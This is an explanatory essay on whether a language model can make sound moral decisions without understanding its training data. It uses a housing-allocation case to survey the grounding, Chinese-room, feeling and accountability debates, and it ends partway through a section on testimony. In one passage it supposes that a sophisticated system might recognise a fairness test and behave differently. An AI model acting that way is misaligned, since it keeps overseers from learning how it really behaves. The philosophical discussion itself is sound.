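# Can an AI system make the right decision if it does not fully understand its training data?

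## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer and act as they want. Whatever it contains about human affairs comes from things people recorded, such as books, web pages, forms and files on past decisions. People already use such models as companions and medical advisers. In their *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) expect them to make more and more decisions on people's behalf. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model understands what its training text is about, and whether it has to in order to make a sound decision when people's needs conflict.

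Suppose a housing office has one vacant flat and two households that need it. A mother with two young children has been sleeping at her sister's since she lost her lease. A man of 58 with a heart condition has spent most of the last two years in emergency shelters. Both have filled in the office's form, giving their income, disabilities, where they slept last month and what help they want. The office gives the two files to a language model and asks who should get the flat.

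Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Street-Level AI*. They prompted a model to send one of two households to transitional housing, a scarce long-term service, and the other to an emergency shelter. One experiment used ten pairs of household profiles from homelessness services in St. Louis, which listed the number of adults and children, monthly income, disability and the services requested. Another used people's own answers to intake questionnaires. Offices of this kind often compute a vulnerability score from such answers, and a caseworker then considers the score but may depart from it. Pokharel and colleagues call a choice vulnerability-oriented if it favours the household in greater need, and outcome-oriented if it favours the household less likely to become homeless again. Neither the mother's file nor the man's records which of these aims the office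 should pursue.

### How a language model is made

Developers begin by collecting an enormous amount of text, and often images and audio, from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI for policymakers, they then remove duplicates, filter out some of the harmful material and put the rest into a form the program can learn from.

Pretraining comes next. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), describes the steps. The program splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal settings (its weights) to make that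 token slightly more probable. For a leading model, this process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers.

Suppose the training text includes an old caseworker's note: family of four, one room, mould on the walls, high priority. Pretraining pushes the model towards predicting "high priority" after a description like that because the caseworker wrote those words, and it would do the same if the caseworker had been wrong.

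Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on a chosen set of examples, such as good answers to housing queries. They may have people rate its answers and reward the kind people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass a check for correctness. Moral cases rarely allow such a check. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, contrasts them with problems in maths and code, which often have objectively correct answers. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

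The model has no contact with the people behind the files, and it never gets a label for which past decisions were right. It may have processed thousands of accounts of eviction and heart disease, and photographs too, but those are records that somebody made, not the mother and the man themselves. The office's archive shows who received a flat in 2019, and perhaps what happened to them afterwards, but not whether the flat should have gone to somebody else. The ratings used in post-training come closest to such a label, but they record which answers the raters preferred.

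### Three gaps between the data and the decision

When critics object that a model works from data it cannot fully interpret, they may have any of three gaps in mind.

Philosophers call the relation between a word and the particular thing or kind of thing it picks out *reference*, and they call whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about *grounding*. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain the difficulty of grounding with a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a system that knows no language must learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each string of characters it looks up leads to more strings, never to the things they refer to. In the housing office, a caseworker who reads "mould" in a file has seen mould and knows the smell, while the model has the word's connections to other words, such as "damp", "asthma"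 and "landlord". Researchers also use "grounding" for several other relations, including a link to the senses and a link to what a speaker means to communicate, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference is the one at issue here.

What people chose can differ from what was worth choosing, however the terms are defined. Suppose the archive shows that most flats went to families with children. The staff may have thought children's welfare mattered most, but the families may simply have had more persistent advocates, or the single men's forms may have lain unread through a busy winter. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) describes homelessness caseworkers as short of both time and information, in agencies whose objectives may be ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in general form. They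 treat behaviour as the joint product of a person's values and a "planner", the more or less rational process that turns those values into action. An observer sees only the behaviour. To infer the values, the observer needs what they call a normative assumption, for instance that leaving the men's forms unread was an oversight and not a policy.

Finally, a written file differs from the situation it describes. The mother wrote "staying with family". Her form has no box for the brother-in-law who wants her out by Friday, and she might have left him out even if it had one, for fear of a visit from child protection. The man may have played down his illness out of pride. The office's vulnerability score is even further removed from the situation. It is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the office cares about, which is need. Much research on models and morality uses *vignettes*,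 short written descriptions of a case. The philosopher Lazar remarks in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that anyone who has reduced a real choice to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The writer of a vignette has picked out the case's *morally relevant features*, the facts that count for or against an action, and dropped most of the rest.

Closing one of these gaps doesn't necessarily close another. For example, a caseworker who visits the sister's flat learns about the brother-in-law but still has to decide whether the office's past allocations are worth copying.

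### Understanding, performance and competence

"Understanding" also has more than one meaning in this debate. Some writers use it to mean reference, so a system understands "heart condition" only if the phrase, as the system uses it, is about heart conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the weaker claim that grounded words may be a step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it.

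Moral philosophers more often use "understanding" to mean a grasp of reasons. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, defines moral understanding as understanding why a moral claim is true, and describes this as a set of abilities. Suppose the man should get the flat because he is ill. An official who understands this can follow a colleague's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can conclude from his illness that he should get the flat and, given that conclusion, identify his illness as the reason. She can also do both in a similar case, so when a woman on dialysis applies the next month, the official sees that the same sort of reason applies. Someone who has only learned that the man should get the flat may be unable to do any of this. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, thinks this definition is incomplete because people also show moral understanding when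 they see how a consideration bears on what to do, even if they have not worked out which act is right.

The ability to carry a reason over to a new case matters outside ethics as well. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding in general to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds that a model might have:

- Conceptual understanding links different descriptions of one thing, as when "on my sister's sofa" and "no tenancy, staying with relatives" register as the same condition.
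- State-of-the-world understanding links facts, such as that this mother has no lease and two children.
- Principled understanding captures a rule that ties many facts together, which lets it reach cases that nobody has listed.

These ideas lead to a distinction that is central to much of the current research. Haas and colleagues define *moral performance* as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Two models might both recommend the man, one based on his illness and his two years in shelters, and the other based on the length of his file. Their performance on this case is the same, but only the first shows competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, "You can perform well but not understand."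 The difficulty of telling real moral reasoning from an imitation of its wording is called the facsimile problem.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) breaks competence into five testable parts: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, linking them to moral reasons, combining these into a judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Before recommending anyone, a model that can recognise missing information might ask how long the sister will let the family stay.

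Some writers use "moral competence" in a more demanding sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that if moral competence belongs only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. The definition from Haas and colleagues requires only that the answer rest on the right considerations. Freire and colleagues also distinguish moral competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's actions, and from moral status, which concerns whether an entity can itself be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

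### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are three questions here: whether the system can identify the right decision, whether it understands why that decision is right, and whether the office may leave the decision to it. Answering one does not answer the others.

Hills gives an example of a right decision made without understanding. A shopkeeper gives customers the correct change only because somebody told him that this is the right thing to do. The reasons that make it right play no part in his choice. Dishaw describes the reverse. Anna, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone, must decide what to tell her parents. She weighs the wrongness of lying against the sleepless nights the truth would cause them, and decides to hide it from them. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong answer, but Anna understood a good part of her situation because she saw what mattered and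 gave it weight. A model could be in either position. And since reasonable people and traditions answer some moral questions differently, which philosophers call *moral pluralism*, "the right decision" about the flat may sometimes have to mean any decision within a defensible range.

Whether the office may leave the decision to the model depends partly on who answers for a mistake, whether the household that loses can contest the result, and how much harm a wrong allocation does. It also depends on whether the model would act on its own best judgement, since, as Lazar notes, knowing which action the reasons support is different from being disposed to take it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) ties permission to understanding, arguing that legitimate deployment requires public trust and that moral competence is necessary to ground that trust. Others could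 accept a long record of good decisions instead. The office can also delegate only part of the task. It can let the model rank the files for a caseworker, or it can require *deferral*, meaning that in some cases the model passes the decision to a person or asks for more information.

### Four views

Some hold that a program cannot understand the world from text alone, because it has no access to what the words are about. Others hold that moral judgement requires a life and feelings, and that a system with nothing at stake cannot judge what the mother or the man is owed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that records of human choices don't determine the right decision unless somebody adds an assumption about what people value. Lazar argues that models can learn judgement from human records and have already learned a good deal of it.

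| Views | Where they part |
|---|---|
| Text gives no understanding; judgement needs a life and feelings | Whether connecting a model's words to the world would supply what it lacks, or whether it would also have to care what happens |
| Text gives no understanding; records leave the decision open | Whether the missing piece is a link to the world, or an assumption about values that no amount of observation provides |
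| Text gives no understanding; judgement can be learned | Whether a program can pick up what text is about by learning to predict it |
| Judgement needs a life and feelings; records leave the decision open | Whether the lack is in the judge, or in the evidence that any judge would have |
| Judgement needs a life and feelings; judgement can be learned | Whether a system that feels nothing can recognise and weigh reasons |
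| Records leave the decision open; judgement can be learned | Whether what people have written, including their arguments about one another's choices, already carries the assumptions about value that a decision needs |

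## The view that training on text cannot give understanding of the world

Critics made this case against computer programs long before anyone trained a language model. They hold that a program can handle symbols with great skill without ever connecting them to the things they stand for. If they are right, the housing office's model can use "heart condition" and "two children" correctly in a sentence without the words meaning anything to the model.

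### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because its makers had given it a description of how restaurants usually work.

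Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese characters to hand back. He can follow the rules because they identify the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle knows none of this. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

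He also gets stories and questions in English, and a reader would find his answers equally good in both languages. But he understands the English, while he knows only which Chinese shapes to give back in response to others. He has done everything the computer does without understanding any Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

One objection, which Searle heard at Berkeley and called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders then say that a subsystem in the man's head understands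 Chinese without his knowing it. Searle thinks their only ground for saying so is that the answers are right, and whether right answers prove understanding is the question in dispute. By that standard, he adds, the stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

The computer scientist John McCarthy backed the systems reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He wrote that a man who had memorised the rules would be running an interpreter, as computers routinely do. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. If the comparison holds, the man's lack of understanding is a fact about the interpreter, and the program he is running may still understand. Searle's argument depends on the principle that nothing inside a man can understand what the man himself does not, which the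 systems reply denies. Searle does show that good answers don't prove understanding, but it is less clear that he rules understanding out.

Two further replies bear on present-day systems. People at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that some of the Chinese symbols would then come from the camera and others would move the legs, but the man in the room wouldn't know which. Others proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. Searle imagines the man operating a set of water pipes with one connection per synapse, using his English rules to look up which valves to turn, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle therefore means his argument to cover neural networks as well as rule-based programs. He claims only that running the right program is not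 enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines that do, and he says an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepts Searle's conclusion about symbols and asks what else a system would need. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He thinks this would be very hard, though perhaps not hopeless, for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from text, but Harnad thinks they could do it only because they already had a first language and experience of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, and that this version is closer to the one a purely symbolic program faces.

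For Harnad, working out which things a word applies to is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, so it doesn't help much to say "then connect the symbols to the world". In his proposal, a learner first forms sensory copies of the horses it sees, which allow it to tell one from another, and then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" becomes the name of whatever has those features. Once the learner has enough names, it can learn new words from definitions. For example, a caseworker who can recognise damp and knows what a wall is can learn "rising damp" from one sentence.

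Harnad (2025) argues in *Language writ large* that a person who has learned about 1,000 words through the senses can learn the rest from books. To get this number, he and his co-workers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They then looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could reach all the others through definitions. A language model has learned no words through the senses, so Harnad holds that it lacks grounding completely and that more text will not help.

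He admits he did not expect such a system to do as well as ChatGPT does. He also grants it can ground words for its readers. If a new caseworker doesn't know what "atrial fibrillation" is, the model's explanation can teach her, because she already knows what hearts and pulses are.

Harnad and Searle disagree about whether Searle's thought experiment also applies to robots. Searle can do a program's work by following its rules, but Harnad points out that Searle couldn't do a robot's work this way, because seeing and grasping depend on physical equipment as well as on rules. So the thought experiment works against a chatbot but fails against a machine that deals with things as competently as with words. In 1990 Harnad aimed his own argument only at programs built from explicit symbols, and he hoped neural networks would be part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, but *A Philosophical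 Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that an analogous problem arises for any language model trained only on text. Harnad's argument is still taught. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents it to students and concludes that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, listens for a long time, then cuts B off and answers A in B's place. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, retells two of the tests. In one, A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends the instructions and asks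 what B thinks. In the other, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller invite the reader to conclude that the octopus would not know how to respond, since it has no idea what "coconut" or "bear" refers to.

Bender and Koller's octopus example is out of date as a forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to write. Language models now pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that this proves the statistics of enough human text suffice for producing convincing language. The octopus had also listened to only two castaways, while a model has processed the writing of millions of people, including some about bears. But Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on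 the forecast. They could say that a model which gives A excellent advice still doesn't know what a bear is and doesn't intend to tell A anything. *Understanding AI* (2024) replies that large bodies of text mirror the world well enough to give models an elementary grounding.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a different objection in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He denies that the world comes divided into objects and properties, whereas Searle and Harnad, in their examples of hamburgers and horses, treat the objects as already there for words to refer to. Smith thinks people divide the world up, or "register" it, in ways that depend partly on their interests, communities and projects, and that doing this well is an achievement of intelligence.

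The office's form is an example of what he means. Applicants must state where they slept last month by ticking a box for street, shelter, family or own tenancy. The mother ticks "family", so she counts as a person with somewhere to stay. Someone else could have recorded the same facts as three people who will have no home on Friday. The words on the form refer to real sofas and real relatives, but its categories divide up the situation wrongly.

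Smith grants that older AI programs started from ready-made categories, whereas neural networks retain a mass of detail and, in some fields such as game playing, are learning to register things for themselves. He still calls all of this *reckoning*, because the systems manipulate representations that they receive as input. *Judgement* requires a system to be committed to the world that those representations are about, and to treat the world as the authority when the two disagree. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, Smith would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because impossible things don't happen. A system with judgement questions its own categories in the same way and replaces them when they don't fit the situation. Smith doubts that instructions could replace judgement because, as he writes, "Not everything that is important can be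 said." He gives the example of a child who has let a catastrophe happen and protests that he did everything he was told.

Of these arguments, Smith's has the most direct consequences for decisions, since an office that puts the mother in the wrong category may well give the flat to the wrong household. It is less clear what a committed system could do about this that another system could not. A model might also question an impossible file, such as one in which a woman of 30 has a son of 28. Smith could answer that the model is only comparing one record with others, while a good caseworker would phone the woman. If the model could phone her too, part of that difference would disappear. Smith would still demand that the system care whether its answer is true and have something to lose if it isn't, but that demand is more about motivation than about words.

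### From meaning to the decision

Applied to the housing office, the argument about meaning runs as follows:

1. Training on text gives a system relations between words and nothing more.
2. Relations between words do not settle what any of the words refer to.
3. So the system's words refer to nothing, and it does not understand the situation that a file describes.
4. Nobody can identify the right decision about a situation without understanding the situation.
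5. So the system cannot identify the right decision.

Steps 1 to 3 combine what Harnad, Bender and Koller say about text, and Step 4 is an addition. It can't come from Searle, because his thought experiment works only if the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose the third batch of Chinese writing contains the two housing files and the question of who should get the flat. By Searle's stipulation, the room's answer is one that a Chinese speaker might give, so if she would get it right, the room might too.

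The same point holds for a much simpler system. Suppose someone replaces the important words in both files with invented ones, so that the man has a severe *florp* and the mother has two *dands*. The office's guidance is rewritten in the same way, and it ranks a severe florp above dands who have a *quill* for the month. A clerk who has no idea what a florp is can still pick the man. The clerk's choice is right because the people who wrote the guidance knew what the words meant and set the right priorities. A language model has many more such rules to draw on. Its training text covers which illnesses get worse in shelters, what eviction does to a child's schooling, and how officials have defended one choice over another. If the relations between the words match the relations that matter in the case, the model can follow them to the right household without referring to anyone. When it outputs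 "the man", the staff know which man that is and hand him the keys.

A model trained only on text can go wrong when the world changes but the words used to describe it stay the same. Suppose that "temporary accommodation" in a council's files has always meant a hostel with a nurse on site. In spring the council closes the hostels and sends people to motels, but the form keeps the old phrase. A model trained on the old files will still assume that people in temporary accommodation have a nurse nearby. A caseworker who visits a motel will notice the mistake in minutes, but one who never leaves her desk will make the same mistake as the model, even though her words refer to things as well as anybody's. One line in the file about the closures could correct both of them. The mistake comes from a lack of current facts, which a system can have whether or not its words refer to things in the world.

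Whether step 4 is true depends on what "identify" means. If it means seeing why the man should get the flat, the step is plausible, because it is hard to see how a system could weigh his illness as a reason if nothing in it is about illness. A failure of reference would then threaten what Haas and colleagues call the model's moral competence. If "identify" only means arriving at the right answer, step 4 is false, as the example of the clerk shows. The argument gives no reason to expect a wrong choice when the text contains all the important relations in a case. It gives more reason to worry about cases unlike anything people have written down, where the model has no such relations to follow and can't observe the situation for itself.

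### Getting round the problem without solving it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that ungrounded systems can give good answers. They argue that language models do so by exploiting content that people have already grounded, which gets round the grounding problem without solving it.

Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, she consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the machine route, she writes a prompt, the model computes an output, and she interprets that. Only the person also has direct experience of the world. Let *h* be her situation, meaning what she knows, what she wants and what she is asking. The model's answer is sound if every claim in it belongs to the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the sources:

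P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

If the sources list light, carbon dioxide and water as the inputs to photosynthesis, the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. Adding soil would make it unsound, and Floridi and colleagues call any unsound answer a hallucination. They think hallucinations are unavoidable in systems of this design because a model cannot check a plausible sentence against the world.

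On this account, people ground their words by perceiving and handling things, by having reliable causal links to what they talk about, and by being accountable to one another for what they assert. A model picks up the patterns this leaves in text, but the paper holds that this does not ground the model's own words ("inheritance is not possession"). Adding images doesn't ground them either, since a photograph is another representation that somebody made. The same applies to robots if they process sensor data without what the paper regards as experience. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* takes the milder view that understanding comes in degrees and that models combining text with other kinds of input have a shallow form of it.

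Floridi and colleagues concede that a model can be a reliable source where the patterns in the text match what people know, and they recommend trusting it only in areas where someone has shown that this holds. They also leave open whether a much richer physical engagement with the world could amount to grounding. None of this supports the conclusion that a model cannot find the right decision.

Their test does less for the housing office than it does for photosynthesis. Reliable sources contain good arguments for putting the children first and good arguments for putting the sick man first, and the definition allows the human set to include claims that contradict each other. Either recommendation would pass. So would a refusal to answer, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Floridi and colleagues also describe a stricter condition for ambiguous prompts, and this one is more useful.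 Different situations can lead to the same prompt *c*, and a safe answer contains only claims that hold in all of them:

P_AI(h) ⊆ ⋂ P_human(h′), taken over every situation h′ that could have produced c

Suppose two caseworkers paste the same two files into a model. One works for an office that serves whoever is in greatest need, the other for an office that wants as few people as possible to become homeless again. The model can safely recommend a household only if that household should get the flat under both policies. Otherwise it has to leave out the recommendation or ask what the office is trying to do. It lacks a statement of the office's purpose, which a human adviser with perfectly grounded words would also need.

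### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence needs grounding, but they think it does not need a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings tied to things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. By their definition, an intelligent agent has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They concede that prediction needs no grounding, as language models have shown, but argue that the other three do. A system that only predicts does not rank states as better or worse, so it needs some outside source of value. To learn about causes, it must act and see what changes.

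They argue that all of this could happen on a computer. They imagine an agent that browses the internet, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each earns, and shift its effort to whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas.

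Ma and Narayanan expect that in practice artificial intelligence will come first from systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They allow that physical intuition may be out of practical reach without a body. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning, and they acknowledge that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions. Their own definition matters for the flat because it counts even an uncaring program that does only what people tell it as intelligent, if it reaches its goals. An agent that placed households and checked a year later which of them still had a home would be grounded in this sense and would learn which placements last, but the office would still have to decide whether it wanted lasting placements.

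Many language models already take actions as well as answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. A housing model of this kind could message the sister to ask how long the family can stay. Ma and Narayanan would count her reply as feedback from outside, which they see as the start of grounding, while Floridi and colleagues would count it as more text written by a grounded person. They disagree about what the model understands when the reply arrives, but on either account it can now use the Friday deadline.

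## The view that judging what is right requires feeling and a life of one's own

A model that has the information about the Friday deadline still loses nothing if the mother and her children are on the street by Saturday. It has never been without a home, and it won't worry afterwards about the man it turned down. Several philosophers think this disqualifies it from judging what the office owes either household, however well its words refer to things. Some say it lacks a life among other people, others say it lacks the capacity to feel, and others say it lacks the standing to answer for what it says.

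### A dilemma belongs to somebody

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) compares three people who take advice. Adam must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, Zack, who is in a coma and left no instructions. If they stop, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam consults an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a garage engineer decide how to fix his car. Sparrow sees nothing wrong with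 this, but he calls Adam's conduct a caricature of moral reasoning.

Sparrow explains the difference with two premises from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. The first is that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him, and any remorse he feels later will be about what he did. The second is that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life. A woman who once made this decision about her own father may have something to tell Adam because she can "stand behind" her words, while someone else could say the same thing glibly and tell him nothing. Sparrow argues that a machine has no such life, and no face or voice in which people could tell wisdom from glibness, so it can advise Adam only in the way a book can. He also concludes that machines cannot act ethically, because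 they could not feel remorse and so no decision would be a decision *for them*.

Nothing in this implies that the app gives Adam the wrong answer. Sparrow stipulates that it matches the experts, and he holds that moral questions have right answers, since Adam can't make a choice correct just by approving of it. Sparrow denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, as one might for a garage. But if there are right answers, an adviser gets them right more or less often, even if no one can measure how often. Sparrow's stronger point is that Adam's character and history can be part of the dilemma. Two sons looking at the same medical charts may therefore face different dilemmas, and an app that has only the charts could give one of them bad advice.

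*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story to meet this point. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is stuck and time is short. He realises that nobody knew his father better than he did, and that nobody knows him better than Hal, so he asks Hal for advice. Gogoshin expects readers not to blame Adam, and the responsibility is still his. In this version, the personal side of the dilemma is more information, which a machine might have. But Hal's advice can be no better than Adam's values, and Gogoshin accepts that predicting them well doesn't make Hal an expert in ethics.

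Gogoshin also doubts that advice must come from someone with a life of their own. Sparrow remarked that the same sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that a person might read a moral message on a tea towel without knowing anything about who put it there, and rightly decide to take it seriously.

The flat is a less personal matter than Zack's life support. An official who allocates housing should decide as any fair official in that post would. If one caseworker would have given the man the flat and another would have refused him because the two caseworkers grew up differently, he would have grounds for complaint. Somebody in the office must still be responsible for the decision, but that person's life history should have little to do with which household should get the flat.

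### Knowing what it is to be hurt

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity, keeps promises and sometimes betrays its friends, all without feeling anything. She thinks algorithms already resemble such creatures in the tasks they take over from people, such as choosing whom to hire. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

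1. An agent acts for a moral reason only if it understands why the reason matters and cares about it.
2. Understanding what it is to hurt someone requires having felt pain, and caring about anything requires the capacity to feel.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because that person knows what pain is like. But if a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts and asks it to stop, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason. The second step rests on Hume's view that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act. In a system without feelings, Véliz writes, values will be "items on a list", perhaps with a number beside each for its weight. She admits that she can't prove the third step, but she puts the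 burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms feel.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, deny that acting for reasons requires feeling. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens need a sense of justice: the capacity to understand principles of justice, to apply them, and to act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. Understanding and applying principles are testable cognitive abilities, while acting from them seems more a matter of feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls was worried about citizens who obey only while it suits them, because they will defect when circumstances change. On this reading, a system acts from the principles if it would keep to them in every relevant circumstance, including those in which it would gain by breaking them.

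They add that this is easier to check in a machine than in a person. A tester can put the same system in the majority and then in the minority in a simulated vote and compare what it does, although a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently. They don't think present systems fully have a sense of justice. The philosopher Jen Semler has reached a similar conclusion about consciousness. According to a notice from the research group MINT, she argues that an entity without consciousness could still act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons.

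Véliz could answer that a steady disposition is still not care. She may be right, but the office could still get sound recommendations from it. Her main concern is that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape responsibility for the harm they do.

Véliz's one claim about error is that an algorithm follows instructions, which are at best proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but that instruction fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the next unforeseen case will need another. Véliz allows that such a system may get things right "sometimes or even most of the times". Her example fits handwritten rules better than it fits a language model, which can explain why a nurse should vaccinate a crying child although nobody gave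 it that exception. A similar worry applies to language models, since the ratings used in post-training are proxies too. But the mistake in her example comes from an incomplete proxy, and a person with strong feelings who followed the same instruction to the letter would also make it.

### The adviser who feels nothing

Véliz points to psychopaths to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. They can report what other people think is right and wrong but feel no conviction about it. Suppose the housing office has an adviser like this, who has read every file since 1990 but feels nothing for either household. He recommends giving the flat to the man, because shelters are making the man's heart condition worse and the sister will let the family stay another month if the office asks her. Suppose also that this is the right answer and that these are the reasons it is right.

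He would be the wrong person to break the news to the mother, and he may deserve no moral credit for his advice, but his recommendation is still correct. He might even understand it in Hills's sense, since he could have all the abilities she lists.

Philosophers discussed the discomfort of relying on such advice before language models existed. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. *A plea for moral deference*, which defends deferring, lists words critics have used for taking moral views on someone else's say-so, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". These complaints may be fair criticism of the person who defers, but they do not make the advice less accurate.

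Lack of feeling could still lead the adviser to wrong answers in two ways. First, he might miss important details. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks all options would be "on an equal footing" for someone without emotions. A caseworker who winces at "two years in emergency shelters" will probably read that line twice, while the adviser may pass over it. Second, he might see the right answer but not bother to give it, because nothing about the man's illness moves him. Véliz notes that high intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

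Both are predictions about behaviour, and the office could check them by giving him files with an important detail on page nine, or by seeing what he recommends when the honest answer makes more work for him. It should run the same checks on his colleagues. Feelings direct attention, but they can direct it to the mother crying at the desk and away from the man who didn't come in. A system that feels nothing might also have something that directs its attention as emotion does, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention research on "functional emotions" in language models.

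The adviser may judge correctly without having the authority to judge. The same is true of a stranger who knows both households, and an official who has the authority can still get it wrong. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler supposes that developers have built AI systems that are reliable, competent moral reasoners but have no experiences. She argues that there would still be grounds for requiring people to make certain decisions, because such systems would differ from people in their moral status and emotions. If she is right, proof that a model always picks the right household would not be enough to justify letting it allocate flats.

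### Answering for a verdict

A caseworker who recommends the man can be asked why, and can be blamed if she was careless. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think this is part of what makes her words a recommendation. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Anyone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to its conducting electricity, may not call it aluminium, and must give reasons if challenged. The commitment extends to action too, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, doesn't grasp what he has said.

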